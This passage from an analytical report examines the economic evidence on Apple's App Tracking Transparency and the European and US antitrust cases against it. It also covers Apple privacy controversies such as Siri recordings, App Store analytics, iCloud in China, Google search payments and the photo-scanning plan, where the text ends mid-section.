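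Meta supplied the data and the means to run the experiment. Two of the four researchers worked there at the time, and one owned shares in the company. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it because of its findings. Meta benefits from evidence that tracking helps small businesses, but it is hard to fault the design for that, since the researchers compared each campaign with itself.

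Aridor and colleagues used two datasets to study what happened after ATT took effect. One covered 1,801 online shops and came from Grips Intelligence, an analytics firm where one of the researchers worked. The other covered 2,442 advertisers and came from a company that asked to remain anonymous. A UCLA centre, a law and economics programme, and the Marketing Science Institute funded the study.

They first compared Meta campaigns designed to produce purchases with campaigns by the same businesses designed to produce taps. After ATT, the share of viewers who tapped fell by 37% in the purchase campaigns relative to the tap campaigns. An earlier version of the research, Aridor and Che's *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024), reported that taps on purchase campaigns fell by only 7.7% compared with the period before. Much of the 37% gap therefore seems to come from an improvement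 in the tap campaigns. The whole gap counts as harm from ATT only if the purchase campaigns would have improved by as much without it.

The researchers then compared revenue over the 18 months after the change between shops that had relied heavily on Meta and shops that had relied on it less. The 2024 version put the difference at 39%. In the version that *Management Science* accepted, Aridor and colleagues (2025) give a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method. The University of Hamburg's press release, *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*, gives a loss of up to 37.1% for small shops, near the top of that range.

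These losses are also relative, so a shop can have one while its sales grow. Suppose two shops each sell $100,000 of goods a year before ATT. Afterwards, the first, which relies less on Meta, sells $130,000, and the second, which relies on it heavily, sells $104,000. The study would record a 20% loss for the second shop. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss to shops as a whole. If a customer buys shoes from the first shop instead of the second, the gap between the shops widens by twice the price of the shoes, but their combined sales stay the same.

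Even an 8% fall in sales, the bottom of the range, may put a small shop with thin profit margins out of business. Smaller shops bore most of the losses. According to the 2024 version, the losses came mainly from winning fewer new customers rather than from losing existing ones. This fits how ATT works, since a shop can email its existing customers without Meta's help but needs someone else's data to find likely new customers. Shops moved about five percentage points of their advertising budgets to Google, but this did not make up for the losses.

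### What it cost app developers

Many developers earn money from advertisements in free apps, and advertisers pay less to reach people they cannot recognise. Kraft and colleagues, cited by Usercentrics, analysed billions of advertisements in 19 countries and found that in the United States an app earns 51% more from a user who consents to tracking than from one who does not.

Combining this with the same group's estimate of how many people became untrackable gives a rough idea of the loss. If an untrackable user brings in 1 unit of revenue, a trackable user brings in 1.51. The average user then brings in about 1.37 when 72.6% of users are trackable and about 1.09 when 17.9% are, a drop of about 20%. This assumes that ATT did not change what advertisers pay for either kind of user, which is probably not quite true. Advertisers may have bid more for trackable users once they became scarce,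 and the people who consent may be more valuable for other reasons.

Some developers reported somewhat larger losses, of 25% to 30% or more, to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, according to PPC Land. Developers who lost a lot had more reason to tell a regulator, so these reports probably overstate the average loss.

If losses of this size had made apps unprofitable, developers would probably have left the App Store or stopped creating new apps. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, looked for signs of this in data from AirNow, a commercial supplier, on every app in Apple's and Google's stores during the 18 months around the change. They have revised the paper several times, most recently in June 2026.

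Over the period after ATT, the number of new apps arriving in each category of Apple's store fell by about 16% on average relative to Google's store. The drop was sharp, but new arrivals recovered within weeks. Developers already in the store mostly stayed. They used slightly less advertising software and slightly more payment software. They also updated their apps a little less often. In a typical month, the chance that a developer would update a given app fell by 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.8%. Cheyre and colleagues regard these changes as trivial. That is a fair description of the whole market, although a fall of a tenth in updates is more than trivial.

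They also acknowledge that they could not observe developers' profits or advertising revenue. Leaving an app in the store costs little, so a developer who lost a quarter of their income could still appear in the data as a survivor. The findings and the developers' complaints to the British regulator can therefore both be true.

Reinhold Kesler, an economist in Düsseldorf, found that ATT barely changed the share of Apple apps that charge users, though many people had expected developers to replace lost advertising revenue this way. He repeatedly collected data from the public pages of about 584,000 Apple apps and 901,000 Google apps. According to PPC Land's account of the latest version of his study, from July 2026, ATT raised the share of Apple apps with an upfront price by 0.07 percentage points, or about seven apps in every 10,000. The share offering in-app purchases rose by 0.10 points,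 but even that small effect is doubtful because the two stores were already diverging before ATT.

### What users gained

The most direct benefit is that people can now refuse with one tap to let companies follow them between apps, and companies can no longer track the large majority of American iPhone users by the old method. It is hard to put a value on this because, as the gift-card experiment showed, how much people value privacy depends on whether they think of it as something they already have.

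Less tracking might reduce fraud, because criminals can use personal data to choose victims and impersonate companies those people deal with. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the United States by comparing changes in financial fraud complaints across zip codes with different shares of iPhone users. (Bo Bian also led the study of privacy labels and downloads.) ATT affected only iPhones, so it should have reduced fraud more in areas where more people own one. The complaint data came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency, rather than a company with a stake in the result.

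In the June 2023 version, Bian and colleagues estimated that if 10% more people refuse tracking, fraud complaints in an average zip code fall by about 3%. In the 2024 version, they and a new coauthor, Devesh Raval, found that the fall was concentrated in complaints about companies that collected a lot of data and protected it poorly.

This last finding makes the study more convincing. Areas with many iPhones tend to be richer, and fraud may have changed differently in rich and poor areas during 2021 for reasons unrelated to Apple, such as the end of pandemic support payments. But it is harder to see why that difference would appear mainly in complaints about companies that are careless with data. Complaints are still an imperfect measure of fraud, because many victims never complain and some people who complain are mistaken. The campaign group EFF, which favours strict limits on tracking,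 called the study "small but promising".

Users may also have lost something. Wernerfelt and colleagues checked people's purchases six months after their experiment and found that ads targeted using purchase data had won more long-term customers per dollar. This may be because such ads introduce people to products they like, or because the shops kept advertising to the people they had found. The researchers do not claim to know which explanation is right.

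### How advertising recovered

Meta's revenue fell by about 1% in 2022, to $116.6 billion, its first annual decline. It then rose to $134.9 billion in 2023 and $164.5 billion in 2024. This recovery shows that a company can lose a valuable source of data and still thrive if it has enough data of its own. The $10 billion estimate could still be right, since Meta might have grown even faster without ATT.

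Meta adapted partly by estimating the purchases it could no longer observe when people refused tracking, which it calls "modeled" purchases. Suppose, to simplify, that a fifth of the people who tap an ad allow tracking, and ten of them buy. Meta might then estimate 50 purchases in total, after adjusting for differences between people who allow tracking and people who refuse. The shop gets a usable number, though neither it nor Meta knows who the other 40 buyers are. Meta also improved the AI models that use people's activity inside its own apps, which ATT does not restrict, to choose ads.

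The wider market for in-app advertising is also healthy. PPC Land reports that advertising in apps from Apple's store was worth $151 billion in 2025, about the same as sales of digital goods and services. Some advertisers moved money to Google and to Apple's own growing advertising business.

The latest evidence suggests that developers adapted to ATT in a way that partly defeats its purpose. Kesler followed his original group of Apple apps until 2025. Among the surviving apps, the share whose privacy labels disclosed collecting data linked to a user's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Among newer apps, most of which appeared after ATT, the share was 37%. The increase was largest for contact information, such as names and email addresses.

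Some of this increase is not real, because most apps did not yet have a privacy label in early 2021 and so could not disclose anything. The labels are also often wrong. But the 2025 comparison between older and newer apps avoids the first problem and supports the same conclusion. A developer who cannot recognise users by Apple's advertising identifier has more reason to make them sign in with an email address. Apple shows no prompt when an app collects an email address for its own use, and changing an email address is harder than resetting the identifier was.

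Kesler found little sign of lasting damage to the supply of apps. About 44% of the apps he began with were no longer in Apple's store by March 2025, but Apple had started removing inactive apps in 2022, which probably explains much of the decline. The share of apps with an upfront price rose for two years and then fell below where it started.

Much less is known about the small shops that advertised on Meta. Aridor and colleagues followed them only until October 2022, when Meta was still struggling. Better targeting since then has probably helped the shops that survived, but nobody has measured how much their sales recovered, or how many new shops never opened because finding customers had become too expensive.

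## Did App Tracking Transparency favour Apple's own business?

Apple wrote the tracking rule, enforces it, and sells advertising to some of the same developers it restricts. Critics therefore accuse it of self-preferencing, or using its control of a platform to favour its own services over competitors'. They say ATT cut off the data other companies used to target advertisements, while Apple kept targeting its own with data from the App Store and its other services.

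Apple Ads, until recently called Apple Search Ads, mainly sells advertising space in the App Store to app developers. The maker of a weather app can pay Apple to list it above the search results, or pay Meta to advertise it on Instagram. ATT made the Instagram ad less effective, so one might expect some of that money to move to Apple.

Apple could also gain through its commission. If a free app earns less from advertising, its developer may start charging users, and Apple takes up to 30% of payments made through the App Store. Apple generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, as the German competition authority noted in findings reported in PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

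### What Apple counts as tracking

Apple replies that it doesn't track anybody. It defines tracking as combining data from one company's app with data from other companies for advertising, or sharing it with data brokers, and says it does neither. AGCM's *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025), which contains the full decision of Italy's competition authority, records Apple's reasoning that people know when they are dealing with a particular company but don't know which other companies it passes their data to.

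The decision also describes how Apple targets its advertisements. Apple links each account to details such as age, sex and country, and to actions such as downloading an app. Its servers sort the accounts into groups of at least 5,000 similar people. If a user has agreed to personalised advertising, the phone downloads a list of that user's groups, attaches a new random identifier to it, and sends both to Apple's advertising servers. Those servers can then choose an advertisement without knowing which account it is for.

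This is a real protection, but the dispute is mostly about which data Apple may use at all. Suppose a woman buys extra lives in another company's game. Apple processes the payment, so it treats the purchase as its own data. If the game's developer sends Meta a record of the purchase to help Meta choose ads, Apple calls that tracking and requires her permission. Meta, whose complaint started the Italian case, argued that many users don't realise Apple is involved in such purchases. It also argued that competitors couldn't collect similar data because Apple didn't let them run app stores on the iPhone, although Apple has since had to allow this in the EU.

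Italy's data protection authority accepted Apple's distinction between a company's own data and data from elsewhere. It also acknowledged that a company with many services may build a fuller profile from its own data than a small developer could with outside data. Apple's definition of tracking addresses a reasonable worry, since people can't monitor companies they have never heard of. But it depends on how many companies share the data, not on how much any one of them knows. A rule based on it will least restrict companies that own many services, which include Google and Meta as well as Apple.

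### Two prompts compared

Apple began asking permission for its own personalised advertising with iOS 15 in September 2021, five months after ATT took effect. Before that, the setting was on by default. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Apple for failing to ask. The Italian decision describes both Apple's prompt and the ATT prompt in detail.

| | Apple's own advertising | Other companies' apps |
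|---|---|---|
| What the prompt asks about | "Personalised ads" | Permission to "track" activity across other companies' apps and websites |
| First button | Turn personalised ads on | Refuse tracking |
| Explanation | A long text in ordinary type, which says that Apple does not track the user | A fixed request in bold, with room for a short explanation from the developer |
| How often it appears | Once, for all of Apple's apps | Once in each app that wants to track |
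| If the user has not agreed | Off since iOS 15 | Off |

Apple's prompt for other companies also had a picture of a raised hand, which the German authority considered a warning symbol. The option to refuse comes first in one of Apple's two prompts and last in the other, an order that the writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai quotes, found "particularly damning". Apple says the prompts differ because they ask about different uses of data. That could justify different descriptions, but it doesn't explain the different button order.

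The case for Apple asking only once is stronger. The Italian data protection authority thought this made sense because people use the App Store through a single Apple account, whereas each outside app belongs to a different company.

Outside developers in Europe face the further burden of showing users two consent prompts on Apple devices, compared with one on Android. Privacy law already requires developers to get consent before they use personal data for advertising, and Apple's prompt does not give users enough information for that consent to be valid, so developers show their own prompt as well.

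### France

French associations of publishers and advertisers complained about ATT in October 2020, before it took effect. France's competition authority declined to block the rule but kept investigating, and in March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position in the distribution of iPhone apps between April 2021 and July 2023.

The Autorité de la concurrence did not object to ATT's aim of stronger privacy protection, which its *Targeted advertising* calls "not at its core problematic". It reasoned that a dominant company may set stricter privacy rules than the law requires, but only if they are necessary and proportionate. It concluded that Apple's implementation of ATT was neither, mainly because developers had to ask for consent twice. It also criticised Apple for treating its own advertising more leniently.

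The double request makes it easier to refuse than to agree, because users must accept both prompts to consent but can refuse at either one. Suppose 60% of users agree to the developer's prompt, and 60% of those then agree to Apple's. Only 36% of users end up consenting, although most of those asked agreed each time.

The CNIL advised that, with a few small changes, Apple's prompt could collect legally valid consent without a second prompt and still make refusing as easy as accepting. This is some of the best evidence against Apple, since it suggests that the second prompt burdened developers without protecting users any better.

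The fine equalled less than four hours of Apple's worldwide revenue in 2024. The authority also ordered Apple to publish a summary of the decision but did not require any specific changes to ATT (Mobile Dev Memo, *Apple forced to restructure ATT*). Apple appealed and left the prompt as it was. According to SRI (2026), a trade association that had joined the complaint, Apple seemed to think that paying the fine was enough.

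The associations then asked a Paris court to suspend ATT. The judge refused in January 2026, and Apple welcomed the ruling, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Still Offer a Key iPhone Privacy Feature in France* (2026). In April, the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations from Apple's appeal against the fine, according to the web page *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, which lists the merits of the appeal as undecided.

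### Italy

The Italian authority opened its case in May 2023 and fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. It treated ATT as an exploitative abuse, in which a dominant company imposes unfair terms on businesses that depend on it. It found that Apple had imposed the terms unilaterally, that they harmed developers and advertisers, and that they were out of proportion to the privacy they provided. To establish this kind of abuse, the authority did not have to show that Apple had gained anything, although it thought Apple had.

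The double request was the main problem in Italy too. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro* (2025) says that Apple should have let developers obtain consent "in a single step", with the same level of protection for users. In the full decision, the authority says it does not contest Apple's right to go further than privacy law requires. Italy's data protection authority supported the AGCM, advising that the law did not require the duplication.

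Apple argued that users wanted stronger protection and that ATT had not harmed developers. Late in the case, it added that ATT was also meant to help developers obtain legally valid consent. The authority replied that Apple's own guidelines refer developers to other prompts for that purpose.

Parts of the authority's evidence were thin. It sent a questionnaire to 1,959 Italian developers and received 465 replies, only 27 of them from developers who earned money from advertising. It interviewed many of these developers, along with larger publishers, but developers who had lost advertising revenue had an interest in blaming Apple.

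The authority ordered Apple to stop the practices immediately, according to *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025). Apple said it would appeal. Earlier in 2025, it had warned that regulatory pressure might force it to withdraw ATT from the EU, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hit With Supersized Fine in Italy Over an iPhone Privacy Feature* (2025).

### Germany

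Germany's case came closest to the charge of self-preferencing. Since 2021, German law has let the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, forbid a few very large digital companies to favour their own services. In its preliminary assessment of February 2025, it said Apple's stricter rules for other companies "may amount to unequal treatment and self-preferencing". It objected to the double request, and to wording and design that steered users towards refusing other companies' requests and accepting Apple's.

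Apple rejected the assessment but offered changes, which the authority made binding in August 2026:

- Apple must remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and bring the wording and button order of the two prompts closer together.
- Developers may use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two.
- They may combine Apple's prompt with the one that privacy law requires, so that users answer only once.
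- An independent trustee will monitor Apple for seven years.

The authority accepted binding promises from Apple instead of completing its case, and it imposed no fine. *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026), by ZAW, a German advertising association that had complained, says the authority found an infringement. PPC Land more accurately reports that it did not. Apple still maintains that its rules were lawful.

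Critics attacked the settlement from both sides. ZAW called it a success that did not go far enough. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argued that it weakens a clear warning and will make users read through manipulative text to refuse tracking. He has a point about the 4,000 characters, which leave a lot of room for persuasion. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said the goal was a free and informed choice, not more consent.

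Apple seems to have kept one advantage. It does not ask users for permission to measure whether its own advertisements lead to installations, on the grounds that this involves no tracking across companies. While the German antitrust authority was consulting on Apple's offer, AppleInsider's *App Tracking Transparency under the gun by German antitrust investigators* reported that this would not change.

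Apple has four months from formal delivery of the decision to make the changes, so the deadline falls around mid-December 2026. The settlement is binding only in Germany, but Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*, reported that the new prompt would also reach other European countries, and Rijo put the total at five.

### Poland, Romania and elsewhere

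Poland and Romania still had proceedings open in August 2026, according to PPC Land, so neither had imposed a penalty or remedy. Because the German authority discussed possible changes to ATT with other European authorities, the German prompt is a likely model for a settlement in both countries. ZAW (2026) reported that Portugal and Brazil had also opened cases.

### Did ATT make Apple's advertising grow?

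Apple's advertising business has grown since ATT, but it was already growing. The best-known evidence that ATT helped is a Financial Times report from October 2021, which called the rule a windfall for Apple. It cited the measurement company Branch, which found that Apple's share of iPhone app downloads that came from clicks on ads had risen from 17% to 58% in a year.

That figure probably exaggerates the change, because ATT also made it harder to count downloads from other companies' advertisements. Suppose advertisements lead to 100 downloads, 20 through Apple and 80 through its competitors. If ATT hides 60 of the competitors' downloads from the measurement company, Apple's share appears to rise from 20% to 50%, although nobody has changed how they advertise.

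Apple gave the Italian authority data that largely avoid this problem, because they measure installations from Apple's advertisements as a share of all installations from the Italian App Store, including those that involved no advertisement. This share rose by about 11% between the first quarters of 2021 and 2022, and was 19% above its starting level by early 2023 and 32% above it by early 2024. These increases are relative, so a share that started at 10% would have reached about 13% by early 2024.

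These figures imply annual growth of about 11%, 7% and 11%. If ATT had suddenly driven advertisers to Apple, the first year would probably stand out more. The steady rise fits Apple's explanation that the business, which launched in Italy in 2018, is young. But advertisers may also have moved gradually as they learned how ATT affected their campaigns. Apple's data start just before ATT, so they can't show whether growth sped up afterwards.

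Meta told the authority that Apple's advertising revenue grew by 250% between 2020 and 2021. Meta has an obvious interest in the case, and even if its figure is right, ATT was in force for only the last eight months of 2021.

Some advertisers said they had moved money because of ATT. The weather service Il Meteo increased its spending on Apple's advertising by 50% between 2020 and 2022, and said ATT had made platforms such as Meta's poor value. But the classified-advertising site Subito stopped using Apple's advertising in 2024 because it had become too expensive.

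A member of the advertising association IAB Italia said gaining a new user cost about €1 to €2.50 through Apple and €3 to €5 through other companies. But people who search the App Store are already looking for an app, so Apple's ads may have been cheaper per user before ATT too.

There is less evidence that Apple gained through its commission. In-app purchases in Italy rose sharply between 2021 and 2025, which the authority linked partly to ATT. But Kesler compared iOS with Android and found that ATT had hardly changed the share of apps offering such purchases. Apps that already sold them may have pushed them harder, but nobody has shown that ATT caused much of the growth.

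ATT probably helped Apple's advertising business, since it weakened the main alternatives and several advertisers described switching. How much it helped is unknown. A better test would compare advertisers that had relied heavily on tracking with those that had not, over several years before and after the change, and check whether the first group moved more of its spending to Apple.

### The American charge of selective privacy

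The US Department of Justice and a group of states brought a broader case against Apple in March 2024, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly in smartphones. The case mainly concerns Apple's restrictions on products such as messaging apps, smartwatches and digital wallets, rather than ATT. Apple says many of these restrictions protect privacy and security. In the complaint, the plaintiffs call this defence an "elastic shield" that stretches or shrinks to suit Apple's financial interests.

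The department cited cases in which Apple had apparently chosen the less private option. For example, text messages between iPhones and Android phones lacked the end-to-end encryption that protects messages between iPhones, and Apple accepted payments to make Google the default search engine in Safari. Apple denies the charges and says the lawsuit threatens the features that set its products apart. In June 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the allegations could amount to a violation if true. The department must still prove them.

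The argument is useful because it concerns a pattern of decisions. Apple may sincerely intend any single restriction to protect privacy. But if Apple consistently chose privacy when it hurt competitors and gave it up when it cost Apple money, it would be hard to believe that privacy came first. The protections Apple provided would still benefit users.

### Can one rule protect users and hurt competitors?

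App Tracking Transparency (ATT) both protects users' privacy and hurts Apple's competitors, because keeping data from companies that users have never heard of also makes those companies' advertising less effective. Any effective limit on tracking would have hurt Apple's competitors, so their losses are weak evidence about Apple's motives.

The parts of the rule that hurt competitors without protecting anybody are more revealing, and the double request is the clearest example. The CNIL pointed out in 2022 that Apple could easily fix it, but Apple agreed to only when it settled with Germany four years later. This shows that Apple was willing to leave an unnecessary burden on other companies, though not that it created the burden on purpose. Apple may also have wanted to keep developers from filling the prompt with sales talk.

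Selling phones is a third possible motive, and perhaps the most important. Apple told the Italian authority that its privacy measures were part of an effort to make its phones stand out. In Italy, Apple earned €2 billion to €3 billion from iPhones in 2024 and less than €100 million from advertising. If its reputation for privacy raised iPhone sales by 4%, the extra revenue would be €80 million to €120 million, about as much as all its Italian advertising revenue or more. This motive would also help explain the alarming prompt, in which Apple tells customers that other companies want to track them and that their iPhone can stop it.

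Internal documents from 2019 and 2020 would be the best evidence of whether Apple designed App Tracking Transparency mainly to protect privacy or to help its own business. They would support the critics if they showed that managers chose between designs by forecasting how much each would earn for Apple Ads, and would support Apple if they showed that managers rejected designs that would have been more profitable but less private.

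The German settlement could also provide evidence if Apple or the trustee publishes consent rates, because researchers could compare Germany with countries that keep the old prompts. If Germans became much more willing to share data with other apps and less willing to accept Apple's personalised advertising, the old designs probably helped Apple. The fall in consent to Apple's own advertising would be stronger evidence, since some of the increase for other apps might come from developers' longer sales pitches.

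## Do Apple's actions contradict its privacy claims?

Critics also accuse Apple of hypocrisy over its search deal with Google, recordings of Siri users, the App Store's own data collection, its handling of Chinese customers' data, a plan to scan photographs and the use of Google's servers for AI. In some of these cases, Apple told customers something untrue or left out something they would have wanted to know. In others, its statements were true only under a narrow definition. In one case Chinese law compelled Apple to act as it did, and in another Apple earned money from data that a different company collected. False statements do the most damage because customers cannot observe privacy themselves and must rely largely on what Apple tells them.

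### The people who listened to Siri

In January 2019, an Apple billboard in Las Vegas promised that what happens on an iPhone stays there. Six months later, the Guardian published a whistleblower's account of the contractors who checked Siri's responses. According to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019), the contractors regularly heard medical details, criminal activity and people having sex. Some recordings came with the user's location, contacts and app data. Often the user had not meant to speak to Siri, which can start recording when it mistakes another sound for its name.

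Apple had told customers that it used Siri data to improve the service, but had not plainly told them that people would listen to recordings. Slashdot's *Apple Contractors 'Regularly Hear Confidential Details' on Siri Recordings, Report Says* (2019) quotes Apple's reply that reviewers heard less than 1% of daily activations and that it did not link these to users' Apple IDs. Leaving out the Apple ID does little to protect someone who gives their name and address in the recording.

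Apple suspended the reviews about a week after the story. On 28 August, in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), it apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals". It said the sample was less than 0.2% of requests, which could still be up to two million recordings per billion requests. Apple said it would keep audio only from users who opted in, and let only its own employees listen. It would continue to use computer-generated transcripts, so it still received the words of many requests from people who had not opted in.

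The new rules were a real improvement, and The Verge's *Apple was a little behind on Siri privacy, now it’s way ahead* praised the new default. Reisinger (2019), in *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default*, saw Apple turning another controversy into "a marketing moment". Both assessments are fair, but Apple made the change only after someone else exposed the practice.

A class action accused Apple of recording private conversations when Siri activated by accident. Some claimants said they had seen advertisements for things they had discussed near their phones. Apple denied ever using Siri data for advertising, and nobody proved that it had. CPO Magazine reported that Apple agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing and had to delete recordings from before October 2019. The settlement offered American owners up to $20 per device, and heise online's *Siri lawsuit* put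 the total at about nine hours of Apple's profit. Payments began in January 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple is distributing $95 million Siri settlement payouts under ‘Lopez Voice Assistant’* (2026).

### What the App Store recorded

Apple told iPhone users that switching off the "Share iPhone Analytics" setting would disable the sharing of device analytics "altogether". In November 2022, the security researchers Tommy Mysk and Talal Haj Bakry showed that the App Store app kept sending Apple detailed records with the setting off, including what a user tapped, what they searched for, which advertisements they saw and how long they looked at an app's page. Later that month, the researchers reported that the data carried an identifier tied to the user's iCloud account, although Apple had said that its device analytics did not identify anyone personally.

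Mysk and Bakry could read the data only on a phone running an older system, iOS 14.6, whose protections they had removed. On iOS 16 they saw similar transmissions but could not decrypt them. They also could not see what Apple did with the data after receiving it. Some of this collection was unavoidable, because an online shop must receive a customer's search terms to return results. But that does not explain why Apple recorded how long people looked at a page when they had asked it not to collect analytics.

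Users sued within days of the report. Apple argued that the setting did not cover what its own apps recorded about how people used them. In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed much of the case but let some claims about the analytics setting continue, because users could plausibly have believed that switching it off withdrew their consent. This charge comes closer than any other to showing that Apple said something false. Apple's description of the setting was untrue unless its narrow reading is right, and hardly any customer would have guessed that reading.

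In December 2022, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Apple €8 million because the App Store on iOS 14.6 had read identifiers from French users' phones to personalise advertisements without first asking. Users had to go through several menus to turn off the setting that allowed this. The CNIL had investigated after a complaint from France Digitale, an association of start-ups. Apple said it would appeal and that its advertising system protected privacy better than any other it knew of. It had already begun to ask permission by the time of the fine. The fine was small, but it was for failing to ask users' permission, which Jobs said in 2010 should be done clearly and repeatedly.

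### iCloud in China

A Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 required companies to store certain data about Chinese customers inside the country. In February 2018, Apple handed operation of its Chinese iCloud service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. It also moved the encryption keys for those accounts from the United States to China. Apple told customers about the transfer beforehand, and they could close their accounts if they objected. Under the new terms, both companies would have access to the data.

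The New York Times reported in May 2021, using internal documents and interviews, that state employees physically managed the computers in the data centre at Guiyang and that Apple stored the encryption keys in the same facility. The newspaper found no evidence that the government had broken in, but the security experts it consulted thought Apple would find it nearly impossible to stop officials who tried.

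The arrangement also let the Chinese government request data from Apple's Chinese partner instead of from Apple. American law restricts what an American company may give to foreign police, but the partner, which now legally owned the data, was subject only to Chinese law. Apple replied that it had never compromised the security of its users in China and that it still controlled the keys. According to the Times, Apple had given Chinese authorities the contents of iCloud accounts in nine cases by mid-2020. It granted such requests far more often in the United States, so customers in China have less to fear from the requests Apple grants than from access it would never learn about.

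The law applied to any company offering cloud storage to Chinese customers, but Apple chose to stay in China. Greater China, which in Apple's accounts includes Taiwan and Hong Kong, brought in $68 billion in the company's 2021 financial year, about 19% of its revenue. Apple could perhaps have stopped offering iCloud in China while still selling phones there, though the phones would have been less appealing. It challenged Britain's demand for iCloud data in a tribunal, but no comparable public challenge in China has come to light, and one would have had little chance in a Chinese court. Legal compulsion therefore excuses most of what Apple did in China, but not advertising privacy as a fundamental human right without mentioning that the protection varies with the government.

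### Google's payments for Safari searches

Apple's advertisements attack Google's browser, yet Apple's own browser, Safari, sends searches to Google unless the user changes the setting, and Google pays Apple for them. Safari blocks third-party cookies, but that doesn't hide these searches from Google.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) dates the arrangement to 2005. Google feared that Yahoo might replace it in Safari, so it began giving Apple a share of its search-advertising revenue in return for being the only default search engine. The size of the payments stayed secret until January 2016, when a lawyer for the software company Oracle disclosed in a separate lawsuit that Google had paid Apple $1 billion in 2014. In its trial slides for the government's antitrust case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) put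 Apple's share at 36% of net advertising revenue from the searches the deal covered. The court estimated the 2022 payment at $20 billion, about a sixth of Apple's operating profit.

A $20 billion payment at a 36% share implies that Google earned about $56 billion from these searches in Safari. Because Apple receives a percentage instead of a fixed fee, it earns more whenever Google earns more from them. When Cook warned regulators in Brussels about the "data industrial complex" in 2018, Apple was receiving a share of revenue from Google, the largest company in that complex.

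Axios asked Cook about this in a television interview a month after the speech. He said that Google's search engine was the best and pointed to the tracking protections Apple had built into Safari. His case was reasonable, since a default search engine that gave poor answers would annoy customers, and many of them would switch to Google anyway. Search advertising also depends less on tracking than most other kinds.

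The court evidence also partly helps Apple. In 2007 Apple wanted to offer users a screen for choosing a search engine, and in 2009 and 2012 it asked for the freedom to pick another default and still receive its revenue share. Google refused each time. But Apple seems to have wanted bargaining power more than privacy. Testimony unsealed in 2023 described talks in 2018 and 2019 about making DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not profile its users, the default in Safari's private browsing mode. John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of search, opposed the idea. He doubted that DuckDuckGo was as private as it claimed, because it relied on Microsoft for results. DuckDuckGo's chief executive believed that Apple's contract with Google was the obstacle. Either way, Apple considered a default that it could have presented as more private, but kept Google, which paid to be the default.

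Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through these deals. His concern was competition, not privacy, and his remedies leave most of Apple's income from them in place. Google can still pay for default placement but not for exclusivity, and Quartz reported that default deals can last only one year at a time. Mehta feared that cutting off payments would cause "substantial — in some cases, crippling" harm to Google's partners and to consumers, as quoted by AppleInsider. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026).

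Google has appealed, and the government has cross-appealed, seeking a ban on payments. In its October 2026 brief, the government argues that without a ban, device makers will stay with Google because nobody else can pay as much. Both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Apple has never promised to refuse money from companies that depend on personal data, so accepting such payments does not make its statements false. But the payments weaken the argument in Cook's 2014 letter that Apple's business model keeps it honest, because a sixth of its operating profit came from another company's advertising.

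### The plan to scan photographs

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would soon check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Many companies already did such checks on their own servers. Apple proposed to do part of the work on the customer's phone, as follows:

1. **Child-safety organisations supply hashes of known images.** A hash is a short code calculated from a picture. Apple said it would use only hashes that at least two organisations, operating under different governments, had both supplied.
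2. **Apple scrambles the list and includes it in the phone's software.** The scrambling uses a secret that only Apple's servers have, so nobody can read the list by taking a phone apart.
3. **The phone calculates a hash for each photograph on its way to iCloud.** Apple's method, NeuralHash, was designed to give the same result if somebody had resized the picture or changed its colours.
4. **The phone attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload.** The voucher contains the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy of the photograph. The phone itself cannot tell whether there was a match.
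5. **Apple's servers can open the vouchers only after about 30 matches.** Below that number, they cannot read the contents of any of them.
6. **A second, different hash checks the matches, and then an employee looks at the copies.** If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

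Step 5 relies on a technique called threshold secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, someone with only one point learns nothing about the key and needs a second to work it out. A more complicated curve can require 30 points instead of two. Each matching voucher gives Apple one point, so Apple learns nothing about the key until it has 30 matches, when it can work out the whole key.

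The threshold also protects innocent people from errors. Apple found three false matches when it tested 100 million ordinary photographs and, to be safe, assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, an account with 100,000 photographs would have 0.1 false matches on average. If errors are independent, an account would need close to six million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion, Apple's annual limit for each account. Errors may not be independent, since people take many similar pictures of the same thing, but the margin is very large.

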